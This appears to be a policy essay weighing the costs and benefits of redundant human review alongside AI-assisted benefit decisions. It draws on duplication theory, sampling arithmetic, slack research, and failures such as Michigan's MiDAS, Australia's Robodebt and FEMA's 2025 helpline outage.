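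In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer, using a simple security system. Shared failures made adding guards backfire, and shirking made that worse. Extra risk-taking did not cause a backfire. A simulation can show only that the reasoning is consistent, since its author has to choose how strong each mechanism is.

Game theorists have asked when it is rational to let someone else do the work. Suppose an examiner cares whether a claim is decided correctly but finds checking tiresome. If she catches 90 percent of errors and works alone, checking raises the chance of catching an error by 90 percentage points. If an equally good colleague has already checked, she adds only 9 points, because just 10 percent of errors remain. She may decide that isn't worth the effort. If each of them catches 50 percent, her contribution falls only from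 50 points to 25, so she has more reason to check than when both catch 90 percent.

Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled a politician who chooses how many agencies to give the same task. Several agencies can do worse than one, because each leaves the effort to the others. According to Doran, duplication raised reliability in the model only when each agency had a moderate chance of success and found the effort easy, which fits the example of the two examiners. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short paper with a simpler model, likewise finds that free-riding can make a more redundant system less reliable, even if cost is not a concern.

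In Ting's model, duplication still helps when the agencies' aims differ from the politician's. If examiners care mainly about closing claims and the legislature cares about accuracy, a second set of reviewers makes the results more accurate. Duplication helps less if even one agency already shares the politician's aims, since that agency would do the job properly by itself. It may also be unnecessary if the politician can take the task away from an agency that does it badly. By that reasoning, the disability agency could threaten to cancel its AI supplier's contract instead of paying for a rival method, but the threat works only if the agency can tell when the tool has got worse.

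### Overlap that nobody chose

Doran thinks that Congress rarely creates overlapping programs as backups, although Landau's defence of duplication might suggest that it does. He cites 82 federal programs to improve teacher quality and 80 to promote local economic development, and attributes such numbers to the committees that write legislation.

Congressional committees oversee overlapping policy areas. Members want to help their constituents, raise their committee's standing and make good policy, and a new program can do all three. The House education committee can therefore create a college scholarship at the Education Department while the tax committee creates a tax credit for college costs at the Treasury. The agriculture and science committees can add more scholarships. Members outside a committee have little chance to trim its proposals. The House often bars amendments from the floor,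 and when the two chambers reconcile their versions of a bill, the committee's members usually dominate the negotiations and can remove changes they dislike.

So the existence of two programs is no evidence that anyone thought two were better than one. Doran sees some benefit in the arrangement, because committees with jurisdictions to defend learn a lot about their subjects, but the duplicate programs are a by-product. Redundancy can also burden the people an agency deals with. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied partnerships between government and private contractors in China and linked redundant bureaucracy to higher compliance costs.

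Doran's theory covers programs that Congress creates, not duplication that an agency sets up itself, as with the five examiners. But it still suggests which duplicates will survive cuts. A scholarship program has a committee that created it and constituents who receive the money, while a review track that an agency started has neither. An efficiency drive may therefore remove the duplicates with the least political support rather than the most wasteful ones.

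### Savings, mandates and backlogs

Since 2011, GAO has had to report every year on federal programs with duplicative goals or activities. The latest edition, *Opportunities to Reduce Duplication, Overlap, and Fragmentation* (2026), counts 2,148 suggestions to Congress and agencies over the years. Congress and agencies have at least partly carried out 77 percent of them. GAO credits these changes with about $774.3 billion in financial benefits, $49.3 billion more than it reported in the previous edition.

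This is the critics' most impressive number, but GAO calls it a rough estimate, built from sources with different methods and time periods. It covers any cost saving or revenue increase GAO recommended in these reports, whether or not duplication was the problem. Of the 38 new topics in 2026, 17 concern duplication, overlap or fragmented responsibilities. One of the largest savings still available, $156.9 billion over ten years, is unrelated to spare staff and would come from Medicare paying the same rate for a visit to a hospital outpatient department as for one to a doctor's office.

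The duplication GAO wants to remove is often different from a second review. For example, it recommends that agencies share payroll services instead of each running its own. Merging two payroll offices removes no check, because they pay different people, whereas two examiners who decide the same claim check each other. GAO also accepts that it can be appropriate for several agencies to work on the same large or complex problem, and it asks for better management of overlap as well as less of it.

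The stated purpose of President Trump's February 2025 order on "workforce optimization" is to restore accountability to the public by removing waste, bloat and insularity from the bureaucracy. It required agencies to plan for large layoffs, starting with offices whose functions no law requires, and to hire no more than one person for every four who left, with exceptions for public safety, immigration and law enforcement. GAO lists the order among the directives behind that year's staff cuts.

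A democratic argument supports that order of priority. If Congress wanted a function, it could have written it into law, and officials who add others are spending public money on their own judgement. This reasoning matches Niskanen's suspicion of agencies that supply more than the legislature would choose if it knew the price. But the test depends only on whether a law requires the work, regardless of whether the work is useful. An AI-free track that an agency started on its own initiative would fail even if it paid for itself several times over.

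Critics who have nothing against the bureaucracy can still object to the backlog. Suppose the disability agency has 10,000 claims waiting, so that every claimant waits about five weeks longer than necessary. Each year the five examiners re-decide 2,000 claims that other staff are also deciding. If they used the tool like their colleagues, they would instead close 5,000 new claims a year and clear the backlog in two years. A claimant with no income may care more about those five weeks than about a small gain in accuracy. But this argument applies only while there is a backlog, so it supports lending the five examiners to ordinary work for two years more than it supports abolishing their posts.

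### If the tool is better than the examiner

AI adds an argument that earlier critics of redundancy did not have, because they assumed a second reviewer was roughly as good as the first. Suppose examiners get 3 percent of decisions wrong with AI and 5 percent wrong without it. If the agency set aside 2,000 claims to be decided by hand, it would get about 100 wrong instead of 60, and each decision would take two and a half times as much staff time. The 40 additional claimants with wrong decisions could reasonably ask why the agency had denied them the better method. The hypothetical agency avoids this problem because it decides each sampled claim both ways, but an agency that kept a separate stream of claims decided by hand to maintain its examiners' skills would face it.

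Some of the best evidence that AI can replace a second reviewer comes from breast cancer screening, though reading a mammogram differs from reviewing a benefit claim. Screening programmes in much of Europe have long paid two radiologists to read every image. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software scored each image for risk, and one radiologist read most of them, while two read only those with the highest scores. The AI group had 44 percent fewer readings, yet its radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. False alarm rates were similar, at 1.5 percent with AI and 1.4 percent without it.

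In a 2026 follow-up in *The Lancet*, Gommers and colleagues counted the cancers found between screenings, many of which the radiologists may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference was too small to show that AI reduced such cancers, but the results did show that it was no worse. A health service that kept all its second readers would have done more work and found fewer cancers.

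Other research also casts doubt on keeping a human in the loop. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. If that holds for disability claims, a critic could go further than closing the track and ask why 100 examiners are correcting drafts.

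Average accuracy, however, does not show how the errors are distributed. Suppose 2,000 of the agency's 100,000 claims come on a medical form that the tool misreads, and nine in ten of the AI-assisted decisions on those claims are wrong. If those 1,800 errors are added to 1,200 scattered among the other 98,000 claims, the overall error rate is still 3 percent. Unaided examiners who are wrong 5 percent of the time on every type of claim are less accurate on average, but they get 1,900 of the 2,000 claims on that form right, compared with 200 for examiners using the tool.

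The track would reveal the fault. A random sample of 2,000 claims would include about 40 on that form, and about 36 of the AI-assisted decisions on them would be wrong. The unaided examiners would get about 34 of those 36 right, and 34 disagreements over one form are hard to miss. Once the agency had repaired the fault, the error rate would fall from 3 percent to a little over 1 percent, so the reviewers would have helped improve the tool despite being less accurate than it.

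The Swedish researchers needed reviewers without AI for a similar reason. They could show that AI-supported reading was better only because, for half the women, two radiologists read the mammograms without AI. Missed cancers are also usually discovered later, whereas a disability agency may never learn that it wrongly refused a claimant who gave up.

But the check becomes less useful as the tool improves. If 3 percent of AI-assisted decisions are wrong, the 2,000 sampled claims produce about 57 disagreements in which only the AI-assisted decision is wrong and 97 in which only the unaided one is. If the senior examiner settles one in ten of these wrongly, she corrects 51 wrong decisions and overturns 10 right ones. If the tool's error rate fell to 0.5 percent, she would see about 10 disagreements caused by the tool and 100 caused by the unaided examiners, and she would correct 9 wrong decisions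 and overturn 10 right ones. The claimants in the sample would be slightly better off if nobody had checked. Ten errors a year are also too few to reveal much of a pattern, unless most of them have the same cause. The agency could ask another unaided examiner to confirm each disagreement, but it would then be paying three people to read the same claim before the senior examiner did.

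## The case for a small sample and a reserve

Under the middle position, a few examiners at the hypothetical disability agency would decide a random sample of claims without AI year-round. As a fallback, the agency would keep a reserve of people with other jobs instead of employing 145 extra examiners.

Using a sample and a reserve instead of a full second track swaps one kind of redundancy for others. *Redundancy as a strategy in disaster response systems* (2017), a study of three large wildfires, distinguishes backup, cross-functionality, duplication and cross-checking, and finds that each has its own benefits and risks. In the disability agency, a full second track would be duplication. The sample is a form of cross-checking, and the reserve is a backup that relies on cross-functionality, because its members can do two jobs. Reviewing claims is very different from fighting fires, but here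 too the risks differ. A sample fails if its reviewers overlook errors, and a reserve fails if its members are busy elsewhere or have forgotten how to do the work.

### How small the sample can be

The size of the sample depends on what the agency wants to learn from it. To estimate an error rate, it needs roughly

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

claims, where *p* is the error rate it expects, *e* is the margin of error it will accept, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. At that level of confidence, about 95 of every 100 such samples would give an estimate within the margin. For an error rate near 5 percent and a margin of one percentage point:

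1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

The agency has to guess *p* before it draws the sample. A guess of 3 percent would give a sample of about 1,120 claims, so 5 percent is the cautious choice. The formula ignores how many claims the agency has, but correcting for that lowers the sample size at 5 percent only to about 1,790 for an agency with 100,000 claims and about 1,820 for one with a million.

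Suppose an examiner works 1,560 hours a year and needs three hours to decide a claim by hand. She can decide 520 claims a year, so the sample takes 3.5 examiners, while deciding all 100,000 claims would take 192. At the slower pace assumed earlier, 400 claims a year or 3.9 hours each, the sample takes 4.6 examiners and all the claims would take 250.

| Purpose | Claims decided by hand | Examiners at 3 hours a claim | Examiners at 3.9 hours a claim |
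|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the error rate to within 2 points | 457 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Estimate it to within 1 point | 1,825 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Estimate it to within half a point | 7,300 | 14 | 18 |
| Include at least one instance of a 1-in-1,000 error | 3,000 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Decide every claim | 100,000 | 192 | 250 |

The figure of 3,000 claims for a rare error comes from a different calculation. If an error occurs once in 1,000 claims, the chance that a sample of *n* claims contains none is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at about 3,000. Such an error would affect 100 claimants a year. The sample of 1,825 would have an 84 percent chance of including at least one of them, but the examiner might miss it. If she catches 80 percent of errors, the agency needs about 3,700 claims to be 95 percent sure of catching one. The agency may also mistake a single instance for an ordinary slip. It would need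 about 4,700 claims to be 95 percent sure that the sample includes two.

A sample large enough to estimate the whole agency's error rate may be too small to estimate the rate for any part of it. If the agency had ten regional offices and wanted to know each one's error rate to within one percentage point, it would need to review about 15,400 claims, which would take 30 to 39 examiners, too many for a small unit.

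The sample is also slow to reveal a change in the error rate. It includes about 152 claims a month, of which four or five would be wrongly decided at a rate of 3 percent. If an update to the tool doubled the rate, there would be about nine. Suppose the agency investigates whenever it finds nine or more errors in a month. Even if its examiners caught every error, it would notice the doubling in the first month only a little over half the time, and it would have a false alarm about once every two years. Until it noticed, it would send out about 250 additional wrong decisions a month. The agency could catch such changes sooner by reviewing extra claims for a few weeks after each update.

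### What the sample leaves uncovered

The 3.5 examiners can audit the tool but can replace less than 2 percent of its output. Making them faster would not help much, because the number needed for the whole caseload would fall in the same proportion.

Ordinary slack doesn't close the gap either. *Efficiency and resilience* (Ball and Menzies, 2023) reports on a roundtable of policy experts and senior officials at Oxford, where Sam Freedman of the Institute for Government warned that a system running at 95 percent of capacity can quickly go over 100 percent in a shock. If the disability agency's five unaided examiners could join the others in using the tool, all 105 could close 105,000 claims, and the agency would run at about 95 percent of capacity. That leaves room for a 5 percent rise in claims. Without the tool, the same examiners can close only 42,000 claims, and the workload is 238 percent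 of capacity.

The roundtable tested none of its ideas, but it suggested a more modest goal for such an event. Ball and Menzies write that going over 100 percent need not be a disaster if a service can recover quickly, for example because its parts are easy to replace. An agency that relies on a reserve accepts that it will fall behind for a while and plans to limit how far.

### Slack that an agency can call on

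Researchers in Stockholm call this kind of capacity "tappable slack", meaning resources that an organisation can activate when circumstances change. These may be financial reserves, flexible staff time or volunteers, provided that the organisation knows how to access them. *How "slack" helps nonprofits stay resilient and true to their mission*, the Stockholm School of Economics' summary of their work, advises nonprofits to separate resources that are merely idle from those they can activate quickly, and to tie both to the organisation's mission. By that standard, a disability agency's former examiners are tappable slack only if they can start deciding claims soon after the agency calls them.

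In October and November 2015, almost 10,000 asylum seekers a week reached the Swedish border, and Church of Sweden parishes moved employees and volunteers into new work to help them, according to the church's *A time of encounters*. *The Church of Sweden and the quest to bounce back better*, by Wijkström, Henrekson and colleagues, compares that effort with the church's response to Covid and names slack and organisational learning as two important factors in its recovery. The example shows that people with other jobs can take on urgent work. It is weaker evidence that they can take on specialised work, since welcoming an asylum seeker takes less training than interpreting a medical file.

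A reserve is much cheaper than a standing track. Suppose each of the 145 reservists spends two weeks a year, or 80 hours, deciding claims by hand to stay in practice. That adds up to 11,600 hours, the equivalent of 7.4 full-time staff, and costs about a twentieth as much as keeping 145 spare examiners. Under the insurance test, the chance of tool failure at which the reserve breaks even is therefore about a twentieth of the standing track's, or a tenth if the reserve would avert only half as much of the loss. The 100 ordinary examiners would need the same practice under either arrangement, which would take the equivalent of another five full-time staff.

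The reservists' practice could also serve as a check on the tool if the agency drew their claims at random and had ordinary examiners decide them too. At 3.9 hours a claim, the reservists would decide almost 3,000 claims a year, about as many as it takes to include a 1-in-1,000 error. But each reservist would decide only about 20 of them and would probably make more mistakes than a full-time examiner, so the senior examiner would have more disagreements to settle. The agency could keep a few full-time examiners for a core sample and use the reservists' claims to supplement it.

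Most of the burden of a reserve comes when the agency uses it. If the 145 people normally hear appeals, appeals will wait while they decide claims. A standing track doesn't delay other work in this way, but the agency pays for it every year.

### What makes a reserve usable

Engineers face a similar problem with spare components. *Practical Models for Determining Standby Redundancy Levels* lists three considerations: how many standbys to provide, how well the activation process works, and what state the standbys are in while idle. A list of 145 names addresses only the first, and 145 may be too few. If 60 percent of the people on the list can come when called, the agency needs about 240 names. If they also work at three-quarters of the normal pace at first, it needs about 320.

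**Current skills.** Staff who decided claims before the agency bought the tool can return to working by hand more easily than staff who have only corrected drafts, but the first group shrinks every year. If 8 percent of those remaining leave each year and the agency trains no replacements, the original 145 will fall to 63 after ten years. The agency therefore needs to teach some newer staff to decide claims from the original evidence. It also needs to test everyone in the reserve on claims with known answers, since two weeks of practice may not be enough.

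Reservists need the original medical records, on a system that still works when the AI supplier's fails. They also need working passwords, up-to-date rules and the legal authority to sign a decision. An appeals officer may have lost that authority when she changed jobs, and restoring it for 145 people during an outage will take time.

The agency can test the arrangement by calling up 20 reservists without warning and counting how many have closed a claim by the end of the next day. Their usual managers should agree in advance to release them, because an outage may leave those managers short of staff too. For example, if the appeals office uses the same AI supplier, it will need its people most on the day the agency calls them up. Outside help can also shrink, as when FEMA, the US disaster agency, lost half its surge support.

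**A known delay.** *Why Resilience in Health Care Systems is More than Coping with Disasters* treats swift access to spare resources, such as backup teams and surge beds, as a precondition for withstanding a shock. In a six-month outage with no reserve, the disability agency's backlog would reach 29,000 claims. If a full reserve started work after one month, the backlog would stop growing at about 4,800, and after three months at 14,500. A reserve that takes three months to assemble would be no use in a one-month outage. An agency that knows how long its reserve takes to start can plan for the wait, for instance by deciding the most urgent claims first.

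### Whether something so small would last

A small, flexible unit is the easiest to absorb into daily work. Ball and Menzies report that day-to-day crises tend to use up capacity in public services, and that budget holders always tend to put everyday needs first. When the disability agency has a backlog, its sample examiners could help clear it by using the tool. A manager can move them for a month, and then extend the move, without abolishing a post or asking anyone's permission.

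The roundtable's favourite example of resilience is the Craigellachie Bridge in Scotland. When Thomas Telford built it in the 19th century, he infuriated his funders by making its abutments four metres higher than planned. Fifteen years later, a flood swept away every other bridge on the river Spey. Nobody could have used the extra height elsewhere in a dry year, but an agency can reassign a spare reviewer at any time.

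Defenders of the small unit reply that a budget office has less reason to cut it because it costs little. The Blavatnik School of Government's *How governments get efficiency wrong* identifies headcount as the first place governments look for savings. Closing a full second track would save 145 posts, compared with four or five for closing the sample.

How much this helps depends on the size of the agency, because a smaller caseload needs nearly as large a sample. An agency with a million claims and 1,000 examiners would need fewer than five people for the sample, less than half of one percent of its examiners. At an agency with 100,000 claims and 100 examiners, they would be nearly 5 percent, so eliminating their jobs would almost meet a 5 percent cut. An agency with 10,000 claims and ten examiners would need about four more people to measure its error rate just as precisely. It would do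 better to accept a wider margin of error or share reviewers with similar agencies.

A low cost is also neither necessary nor sufficient for spare capacity to survive. Britain keeps spending more than £40 billion a year on defence, which Ball and Menzies describe as redundant capacity to deter attack, because the government takes the threat seriously. A low cost gives a manager with a backlog no reason to leave the examiners alone, since he wants their time and saves no money by taking it.

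Losing part of the sample does limited damage at first. If one of the 3.5 examiners moves to ordinary work, the margin of error widens from 1 point to about 1.2, and halving the sample widens it to 1.4. The chance that the sample includes at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 error falls faster, from 84 percent to 60 percent with half the sample. The check can therefore survive a short emergency, but a manager can also defend each reduction as harmless.

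The agency can make absorption harder by fixing the number of claims in the sample rather than the number of examiners. If someone then borrows an examiner, the missing claims can be counted. Ball and Menzies suggest that leadership teams have separate leads for long-term prevention and daily operations. If the sample examiners reported to the prevention lead, the manager with the backlog would at least have to ask for them. The reserve needs more protection than the sample because it has no posts of its own, so it can disappear without any being abolished. Managers only have to cancel the two weeks of practice a few years running. The list of names would look the same as before, so the agency should publish the results of its drills to make the loss visible.

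## Whether removing spare capacity leads to failures

Supporters of spare capacity expect an agency that cuts it to fail eventually, while critics expect most cuts to do little harm. Statistical studies of slack and official accounts of failed public services offer indirect evidence of who is right.

A cut in spare capacity that comes before a failure may not have caused it. If the service would have coped with the capacity still in place, losing it was the cause. If the capacity would have limited the damage but not prevented it, losing it was one of several causes. If nothing suggests that the capacity would have made a difference, the cut only preceded the failure.

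### Slack and performance in firms

The best-known evidence for a curved relationship is Nohria and Gulati's *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (1996). They surveyed 264 departments of two multinational companies, and measured slack by asking managers how much output would suffer if a department lost 10 percent of its staff time or budget. Departments with moderate slack innovated most. In a companion article, Nohria and Gulati (1997) explain that too little slack discourages experiments that might fail, while too much leads to complacency and lax controls.

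A public agency can't use the study to work out where it stands on the curve, or therefore whether a cut would help or hurt. Innovation is also an awkward measure for reviewers because it depends on people trying things that may not work, while the five examiners at the hypothetical disability agency have to decide the same kinds of claim consistently year after year.

*Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (Daniel, Lohrke and colleagues, 2004) looked at financial results instead, pooling 54,249 observations from 80 samples in 66 studies. It distinguished three types of slack. Available slack is money a firm has on hand, recoverable slack is overhead it could cut if necessary, and potential slack is its unused ability to borrow. All three were correlated with better financial performance. Spare reviewers most resemble recoverable slack, since their cost is already in the payroll.

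Slack and performance may be linked because profitable firms can afford more slack. Daniel and colleagues expected last year's slack to predict performance better than this year's, as one would if slack improved later results, but they did not find this for recoverable or potential slack.

Later research has not settled the matter. *Organizational slack*, a study of 529 Taiwanese high-tech companies between 1997 and 2005, found a U-shaped curve, the opposite of Nohria and Gulati's, in which firms with a moderate amount of slack performed worst. Carnes and colleagues (2018), in *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack - Performance Relationship*, call past findings mixed. Their meta-analysis suggests that slack affects performance partly through how firms use it to compete.

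None of this evidence gives a budget office a figure it could apply to human review. A firm's profits usually suffer if it cuts too deeply, but a disability agency that wrongly refuses claims appears to be saving money.

### Texas schools after hurricanes and budget cuts

School districts are a better comparison because they are public bodies and someone else tests their results. In 2005, Hurricane Katrina drove 46,503 students from Louisiana into Texas schools. A few weeks later, Hurricane Rita closed 243 Texas districts for about a week on average. *I've Seen Fire and I've Seen Rain* (Meier, O'Toole and Hicklin, 2010) compared 703 districts to see which ones coped.

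Their measure was the pass rate among all students on the state's standardised test, which averaged 66.4 percent. When evacuees made up an additional 1 percent of a district's students, its pass rate fell by about 0.44 percentage points. Each day of closure beyond the fifth lowered it by about 0.13 points. The worst-affected districts lost an estimated 2.4 points to the arrival of evacuees and 3.1 to closures.

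The researchers then asked whether a larger central office reduced the harm. Central staff can place new students and rearrange the curriculum without taking teachers out of class. They have other work in ordinary years, so they are more like a reserve than an idle second team. On average they made up 1.34 percent of a district's employees. By the paper's estimates, a district lost about 0.56 points with an additional 1 percent of evacuees if central staff were only 0.7 percent of its employees, and almost nothing if they were 2 percent.

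The difference between lean and well-staffed districts could easily be due to chance, so this is weaker evidence for slack than it looks. The estimate of how much central staff reduced the harm had a *t*-value of 0.94 for evacuees and 0.73 for closures, below the 1.65 or so that the researchers required for significance. They rely on the weaker finding that the harm was statistically significant in districts with small central offices and not in those with large ones. Districts that kept more of their teachers from year to year also seemed to cope better, but that evidence has the same weakness.

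Two of the three researchers had earlier studied budget shocks in about 1,000 Texas districts over eight years. When a district's budget fell by 10 percent or more, most performance measures changed little or not at all in the short term, largely because managers adjusted. A few fell both in the year of the cut and in the next, though districts with enough central staff avoided much of the decline. By the third year, the researchers found no significant loss on any of their ten measures. Flink (2014), in a dissertation covering more than fifteen years of Texas data, likewise found that managers kept performance fairly stable through rapid rises and falls in their budgets.

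Budget offices can fairly say that no lasting failure appeared after these cuts. But the cuts were to the districts' overall budgets, and the districts could choose what to give up. A district might replace a departing specialist with a cheaper generalist and still have a teacher in every classroom. If an agency closes its only independent check, managers have nothing similar to replace it with.

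The type of slack seems to matter as well. Across about 1,000 Texas school districts over 17 years, financial reserves appeared to help student performance only during a major budget shock. Spending outside the classroom was associated with slightly worse progress in normal years and did not noticeably help during a shock.

Slack may also affect how quickly an agency can fix problems. Elston and Zhang (2025), in *Ready, willing and able?*, examined 1,430 requests from the UK parliament to government bodies. Bodies with slack were significantly more likely to agree to a change and committed to more precise timetables, and they finished sooner the more slack they had. General capacity did not have the same effect. For an agency with an AI-free track, this finding is relevant to how it responds after examiners find a fault.

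The Texas studies include districts that lost money and did well. The cases that follow are famous because something went wrong, so they can show how losing staff contributed to a failure, but not how often cuts lead to one.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

In August 2012 Michigan had about 1,200 unemployment insurance workers and planned to lay off up to 400 of them. The state attributed the planned layoffs to federal funding, which had fallen because caseloads had halved since 2009, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012). The following month Michigan Public (2012) reported 432 layoffs, which the agency expected to save about $35 million a year.

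The agency was short of people for some of its work, though a cut of about a third is not obviously reckless when the caseload has halved. Kenneth Hreha, an examiner it had laid off, said he had to call 15 times about his own claim before anybody answered. In October 2012 the agency told employees to attend fraud hearings only if at least $15,000 was at stake. It withdrew the instruction the following April after lawmakers objected, according to WKAR's *Michigan agency reverses unemployment fraud decision* (2013). In *Employers*, the Small Business Association of Michigan (SBAM) wondered how a much smaller agency would manage to attend the hearings again.

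The agency then introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) for $47 million. Bridge Michigan dates the installation to 2013, a year after the layoffs, and describes the system as essentially a replacement for people. According to Government Technology, MiDAS decided some fraud cases with no human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, including cases from 2007. It was a rule-based system and did not resemble current AI.

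One particularly damaging rule spread a person's wages evenly over the quarter. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first seven weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six, truthfully reporting no earnings for those weeks. Under the rule, she would seem to have earned $500 in each of them and to have lied about it.

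The state later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings against 49,910 people. The figures below come from SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The higher error rate that people often quote, 93 percent, comes from an earlier review of 22,427 computer-only cases, reported by the Associated Press (2017). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. Some people whose cases were reversed had still owed money. In the last round of the review, most of those the state cleared had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud.

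In the table, findings with human involvement had about half the error rate of computer-only findings. If the computer-only findings had been wrong 44 percent of the time, about 16,500 fewer would have needed reversing. But nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, and the cases that reached them may have been different from the start, so the benefit of having an investigator could be larger or smaller than this.

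By May 2017 the state had reviewed 14,454 of the unemployment insurance fraud cases with some staff involvement and overturned 6,872 of them. In 72 percent of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged the wages, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff involvement had not prevented the averaging error. This was a common-mode failure, because a second examiner who used the same averages would have missed the mistake too. An examiner who asked for weekly pay records could have found it.

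In August 2015, the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone. Removing people from those decisions was one of several causes of the failure, along with the averaging rule and the backlog of old cases. The evidence that the 2012 layoffs contributed is weaker. They came earlier and left fewer people to attend hearings, but the records do not show that the laid-off workers would have checked MiDAS's wrong findings.

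MiDAS is also a loose comparison for an AI-free track, because the people it replaced were the ordinary decision-makers, not a second team that decided the same cases again. Some of the harm fell outside the state's budget, much as it would at the disability agency. The state refunded $20.8 million, which is less than the layoffs were supposed to save in one year. A budget that counted only those two sums would still show a net saving, even though tens of thousands of people had faced false accusations.

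### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia made the same averaging error on a larger scale. Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held yearly totals. Before 2015, a compliance officer would investigate mismatches and could obtain payslips or ask the employer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, described how the government took this step away from its staff. Under the new system, recipients had to explain the discrepancy themselves, often years after the work in question. If they did not reply or could not produce payslips, the system divided the yearly income evenly among the fortnights and calculated a debt. Like MiDAS, it applied fixed arithmetic rules and had little in common with current AI.

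Removing the manual step allowed the department to go from about 20,000 checks a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government expected the scheme's budget measures to save about A$4.7 billion. It demanded about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people and collected about A$750 million, which it later had to repay. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million in compensation.

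Removing the manual step largely explains the size of the disaster. At the old pace of 20,000 checks a year, the department would have needed more than 20 years to reach 430,000 people, even if every check had produced a debt. Officers who asked employers for payslips would also have seen which fortnights people had worked.

The lost checking was one cause among several, and it does not explain why the government used averages in the first place. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that raising debts this way would require a change in the law, and the department went ahead without one. If officials had kept the compliance officers but told them to average the income, they would have raised far fewer debts, but those debts would have been just as unlawful.

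Australia still had some reviewers. In 2017 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, began to set aside debts that rested on averaging. The department did not appeal, though an appeal might have produced a binding decision, and it kept averaging until November 2019. Examiners on an AI-free track could likewise report a fault to no effect if their managers were free to ignore it.

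### FEMA's helpline after the Texas floods

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reduced a different kind of capacity, a reserve of staff for surges in calls. Its helpline takes applications for disaster aid, and in January 2025 it answered 99 percent of calls about the Los Angeles wildfires. As the number of calls returned to normal, FEMA chose to cut its surge support by about half, according to GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, published in April 2026. Officials said the purpose was to free staff to work through older disasters, including a record 56 declarations for individual aid in 2024.

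Floods struck Texas on 4 July 2025 and killed more than 130 people. The figures below, including the percentages, are based on the daily call records in GAO's report.

| July 2025 | Calls received | Calls answered | Share unanswered | Average wait in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 4 | 1,610 | 1,606 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Saturday 5 | 3,027 | 3,018 | 0.3% | 0.1 |
| Sunday 6 | 2,363 | 846 | 64% | 25 |
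| Monday 7 | 16,419 | 2,613 | 84% | 60 |
| Tuesday 8 | 15,639 | 3,602 | 77% | 61 |
| Wednesday 9 | 15,026 | 3,715 | 75% | 62 |
| Thursday 10 | 12,292 | 5,047 | 59% | 40 |
| Friday 11 | 9,471 | 9,456 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Saturday 12 | 3,738 | 3,725 | 0.3% | 0.1 |

FEMA officials told GAO that the calls went unanswered because the agency had halved surge support. This is unusually direct evidence, because the agency that made the cut named it as the cause. In a later report, from August 2026, GAO also attributed the problem to a reduction in call center staff.

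The daily figures nevertheless suggest a second, more sudden loss. The helpline received fewer calls on Sunday than on Saturday, but the number it answered fell by 72 percent. A cut made months earlier cannot explain such a drop overnight. The New York Times' *FEMA Didn't Answer Thousands of Calls From Flood Survivors, Documents Show* gives a likelier explanation. FEMA did not extend its contracts with call center companies when they expired on 5 July, so it laid off hundreds of contractors that day. The *Times*' source for the layoffs was an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter.

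The homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had required her personal approval for any expense above $100,000, and she did not renew the contracts until Thursday 10 July, according to the same article as reprinted by Reader Supported News. WBHM's *DHS took 5 days to fund Texas flooding hotline, federal records show* also reports the delay. By Friday the helpline was answering nearly every call, and callers waited a few seconds. Her department's spokeswoman said that calls surge after a disaster and waits can grow, but calls surged on Monday, not on Sunday.

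The helpline's performance the previous autumn also suggests that halving the surge staff was not enough to cause this. On 10 October 2024, just after Hurricane Milton, FEMA answered 78,105 calls. With half that capacity, it could have answered about 39,000 a day, more than twice as many as it received on its busiest day in July. The comparison is rough, because FEMA may already have had fewer staff than in October when it made the reduction.

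The same records show that even the full reserve could be overwhelmed. In the two weeks after Milton, before the cut, the helpline received as many as 174,000 calls a day and left up to 77 percent of a day's calls unanswered. It did worse in July, after the cut, with about a tenth as many calls.

Some people whose calls FEMA missed may still have received aid. Someone who can't get through may call again several times, and about 70 percent of applicants use FEMA's website. FEMA also gives priority to people who are registering for the first time. E&E News' *FEMA said it answered the phone during the Texas floods* quotes a spokesperson as saying that FEMA's acting head, David Richardson, cited answer rates for only those calls when he testified to Congress. FEMA declined to say how many first-time registration calls there were. It missed 58 percent of all calls during the floods.

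The helpline is a fair test of whether an agency can find people quickly when it needs them, although call center staff are not reviewers. It failed on activation, one of the conditions for a usable reserve. The companies had workers and returned to service within a day of the renewal, but for five days nobody with the authority to pay them did so. A disability agency whose reserve depended on an outside contract or another department's signature would have the same weakness.

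Unanswered calls are also easier to count than hasty reviews at a complaints body such as the Education Department's civil rights office.

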